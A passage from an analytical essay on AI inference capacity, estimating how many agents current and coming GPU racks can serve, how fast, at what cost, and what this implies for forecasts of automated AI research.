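Epoch AI's own researchers have since raised the possibility of a glut. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of HBM from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GPUs manufacturers could build, then multiplied this by the number of agents each GPU could run at once. The hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6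 to $5.3 trillion a year, but leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold annually. Demand must therefore grow faster, prices must fall, or many of the chips will be used for other work.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Estimates like these combine different kinds of chips, usually by adding up their arithmetic speed, which is a poor measure of decode performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index gives each chip's modeled capacity for a fixed workload as a multiple of a GB300's.

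According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent workloads, although the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The index also gives each GPU in a GB300 rack 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server. In SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rack's advantage was larger, between 2.9 and 4.1 times. No single number describes this advantage, because it changes with the speed each user receives.

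To estimate world capacity, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with data on chip sales. Capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A simplified example shows how the two can diverge. Suppose the world has 1 million H100s and adds 100,000 GB300s:

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, in GB300 equivalents | 400,000 | 500,000 | 1.25× |
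| Agent capacity, in GB300 equivalents | 40,000 | 140,000 | 3.5× |

The new chips increase total arithmetic capacity by a quarter but more than triple the capacity to run agents. In the real data, the difference between the two increases is smaller because older chips still account for part of the total and the mix of chips is more varied.

The 4.6-fold growth in capacity is faster than the 3.4-fold that Epoch AI projected in May, but less than half the growth it found in demand. It also depends on a continuing shift to better chips. Once most installed chips are the newest type, capacity can grow faster than total arithmetic speed only if the next generation again improves memory and communication more than arithmetic. Additions of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

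### Fitting a 10-trillion-parameter model

Kimi K2.6 fits comfortably in a rack. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would need 5 TB for its weights alone, more than any eight-GPU server in the table below can hold.

Each user's cache comes on top. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token. A model ten times as large would probably have more layers, so suppose it stores 70. An agent with 140,000 tokens of text then needs 9.8 GB. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the memory of the individual GPUs:

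| System | Memory | Systems needed for the weights | Memory left for caches | Agents whose caches fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 0.64 TB | 8 | 0.12 TB | 12 |
| Eight H200s | 1.13 TB | 5 | 0.64 TB | 65 |
| Eight B200s | 1.44 TB | 4 | 0.76 TB | 77 |
| GB200 rack | 13.4 TB | 1 | 8.4 TB | 860 |
| GB300 rack | 20.7 TB | 1 | 15.7 TB | 1,600 |

With eight-GPU servers, the experts would also have to exchange data over the slower network between servers.

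A GB300 rack can hold 1,600 agents' caches but cannot serve them all quickly. Suppose the model uses 3.2% of its parameters for each token, the same share as Kimi K2.6, and picks experts at random. The next table applies Epoch AI's calibrated losses, a bandwidth of 173 TB per second and a delay of 5 milliseconds per pass. The drafting column assumes eight-token drafts that yield 4.3 tokens per pass, as Xiaomi reported for agents, and the costs assume $2 per GPU-hour:

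| Agents on the rack | Speed without drafting (tokens/s each) | Speed with drafting (tokens/s each) | Cost per million tokens with drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 370 | $109 |
| 10 | 74 | 133 | $30 |
| 100 | 26 | 109 | $3.70 |
| 500 | 16 | 69 | $1.20 |
| 1,600 | 8 | 35 | $0.70 |

A rack of 72 GPUs can therefore run about 100 agents at the speed of today's faster flagships, or one agent at a few times that speed. These figures are optimistic because they leave out prefill and the time needed to write drafts. A deeper model would also have longer delays. Better software would help, since Epoch AI's calibration reflects the average test system and the best systems lose much less performance.

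The newer Vera Rubin rack shows the same tradeoff. Nexithon Technologies reports that in the November results of MLPerf Endpoints, the rack served 1,536 requests at once at 31.9 tokens per second each, or five at 160.9. With only five requests, each ran five times as fast, but total output fell by a factor of 61. Nine in ten first tokens arrived within 0.2 seconds, compared with 9.2 seconds for 1,536 requests.

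### Long tasks and parallel agents

Running more copies of a model lets a system complete more work, but some tasks can't finish sooner no matter how many copies work on them. A task that needs 10 million consecutive tokens takes 3.3 days at 35 tokens per second (the minimum in Epoch AI's estimate), 2.3 days at 50, and 2.8 hours at 1,000.

Whether several slow agents can replace a fast one depends on how much of the task they can divide:

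time = serial tokens ÷ speed + parallel tokens ÷ (speed × number of agents)

Suppose 2 million of the 10 million tokens must be generated one after another and agents can share the other 8 million. One hundred agents, each generating 50 tokens per second, would finish in 11.6 hours. Unlimited agents would still need 11.1 hours, because the serial tokens alone take that long. One agent at 1,000 tokens per second would generate all 10 million in 2.8 hours. In general, slow agents can match an agent 20 times as fast only if less than a twentieth of the work is serial.

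Searching a thousand documents, testing many independent ideas and solving a problem whose answer is easy to check all meet this condition. If one attempt at such a problem succeeds 5% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 99% chance of including a success, and a program can pick it out. Without a reliable check, someone still has to find the right answer among the 100. Debugging often fails the condition because each repair reveals the next error. A long proof can fail it too, because an agent may not know which lemma it needs until it has proved the one before.

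Dividing work among agents also uses more tokens, because each agent has to read the instructions and some of the others' results. Each agent also needs its own cache. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. The formula gives one reason for caution, although it doesn't rule out large gains on work that divides well.

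Long outputs also slow reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful attempts at tasks more likely. In the simplest version, the model must finish a batch of attempts before each update. If attempts run to a million tokens at 50 tokens per second, one batch takes 5.6 hours and 1,000 updates take 231 days. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same updates take 12 days. More chips allow more attempts per update, but do not make the longest attempt finish sooner. If most attempts end after 100,000 tokens and a few continue to a million, many chips could be idle 90% of the time.

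Developers can avoid much of this idleness by starting new attempts before the slow ones finish. The slow attempts then come from an older version of the model, which makes them less useful for training if the delay is long. Serial speed therefore limits how quickly a model can learn from tasks that take days, even when a developer has plenty of chips.

### Speed and copies in forecasts of automated research

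Forecasts of automated AI research usually assume both high speed and many copies. In the AI 2027 scenario from April 2025, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of its best model in March 2027. They do the work of 50,000 top programmers, each sped up 30-fold. By September, 300,000 copies of a stronger model think at about 50 times human speed. The scenario's compute forecast has about a million copies running at that speed by the end of 2027. Steinhardt's main example for 2030 has 1.8 million copies, but they run at only five times human speed.

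The compute forecast puts human thought at about 13 tokens per second, so 50 times human speed is about 650. Some systems already reach this:

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed at 13 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45 | 3.5× |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | about 260 | 20× |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | about 360 | 28× |
| AI 2027, late 2027 | 650 | 50× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | 58× |
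| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed, coding | 1,000 | 77× |

The speed is therefore plausible, but running so many fast copies at once is harder. If each copy occupied eight GPUs, as a single request on UltraSpeed probably did, a million copies would need 8 million GPUs, more than twice the number of GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025. If each eight-GPU server could instead run 16 copies at about 500 tokens per second, as the earlier calculation for UltraSpeed suggests, half a million GPUs would be enough. A large developer could have that many by late 2027.

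Those figures are for a one-trillion-parameter model. The 10-trillion-parameter model in the example would reach only 370 tokens per second with a whole GB300 rack to itself, so a million copies would need 72 million GPUs and still fall short of the assumed speed. AI 2027's combination of speed and number of copies requires either a much smaller model or hardware much better than the racks of 2025.

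Li and Bye's estimate of tens to hundreds of millions of agents doesn't contradict this, because it covers the whole industry's hardware and counts agents running at speeds that systems can serve economically. They also convert agents to workers by hours alone, regardless of speed. An agent that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, so it counts as about four full-time employees.

A more basic objection is that experiments and human review limit research, just as tools and review limit a coding agent's turn. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: three for the model to reason and write code, five for experiments and two for human review. Making the model 20 times as fast cuts its three weeks to one day, but the project still takes just over seven weeks, which is 1.4 times as fast as before.

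More copies can shorten the experiments only if there are chips to run the experiments on, and the copies often need those same chips. In AI 2027, which allows for this limit, 200,000 copies speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because coding is just one part of the work. By September, stronger copies raise the speedup to about 50-fold, although the company is short of computing power for experiments.

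The objection matters less if better models need fewer experiments. A model that thinks for the equivalent of a month before each run might choose better experiments, detect mistakes earlier, or learn as much from smaller tests. Models can also take over the review. Large training runs would still take time, so progress that depends on them would gain the least from faster generation.

### Smaller models and the use of the largest

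Most users may never need a 10-trillion-parameter model at high speed, because smaller models soon match larger ones. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a roughly 725-fold drop (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

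Such a fall in price combines several causes. The newer model may be smaller, write fewer tokens or run on better chips, and the company may accept a lower profit. Only some of these make an answer arrive sooner. If a model needs a tenth as many active parameters, its top speed on the same type of chip is about three times as high under Erdil's square-root rule. If it also needs half as many tokens, the answer takes about a sixth of the time. A price cut from lower profits or larger batches would not make answers arrive sooner.

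Kimi K2.6 illustrates how quickly cheaper models catch up. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, it scores 152, close to GPT-5 (August 2025) and 8 points behind GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Its output costs $4 per million tokens, while GPT-5.5's costs 7.5 times as much. Based on the prices, Epoch AI suspects that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than GPT-5.5.

For this reason, Epoch AI does not expect a shortage to price ordinary users out of AI. Their current uses could move to smaller models, while customers who pay a high price per token keep the largest ones for work such as coding, where the latest capabilities are worth the most. A developer might not sell its largest model widely, and instead use it for its own research or to write training data for smaller models that serve the public. One rack running the large model for 100 agents could in this way improve answers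 for millions of people.

Benchmark prices probably overstate how well small models can replace large ones. A multiple-choice science question takes one short chain of reasoning, but an agent may have to make hundreds of decisions without a serious mistake. A small model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of completing a 200-step task without error, compared with 82% for a larger model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. On such tasks, the larger model can finish sooner even if it writes each token several times more slowly, because it starts over less often.
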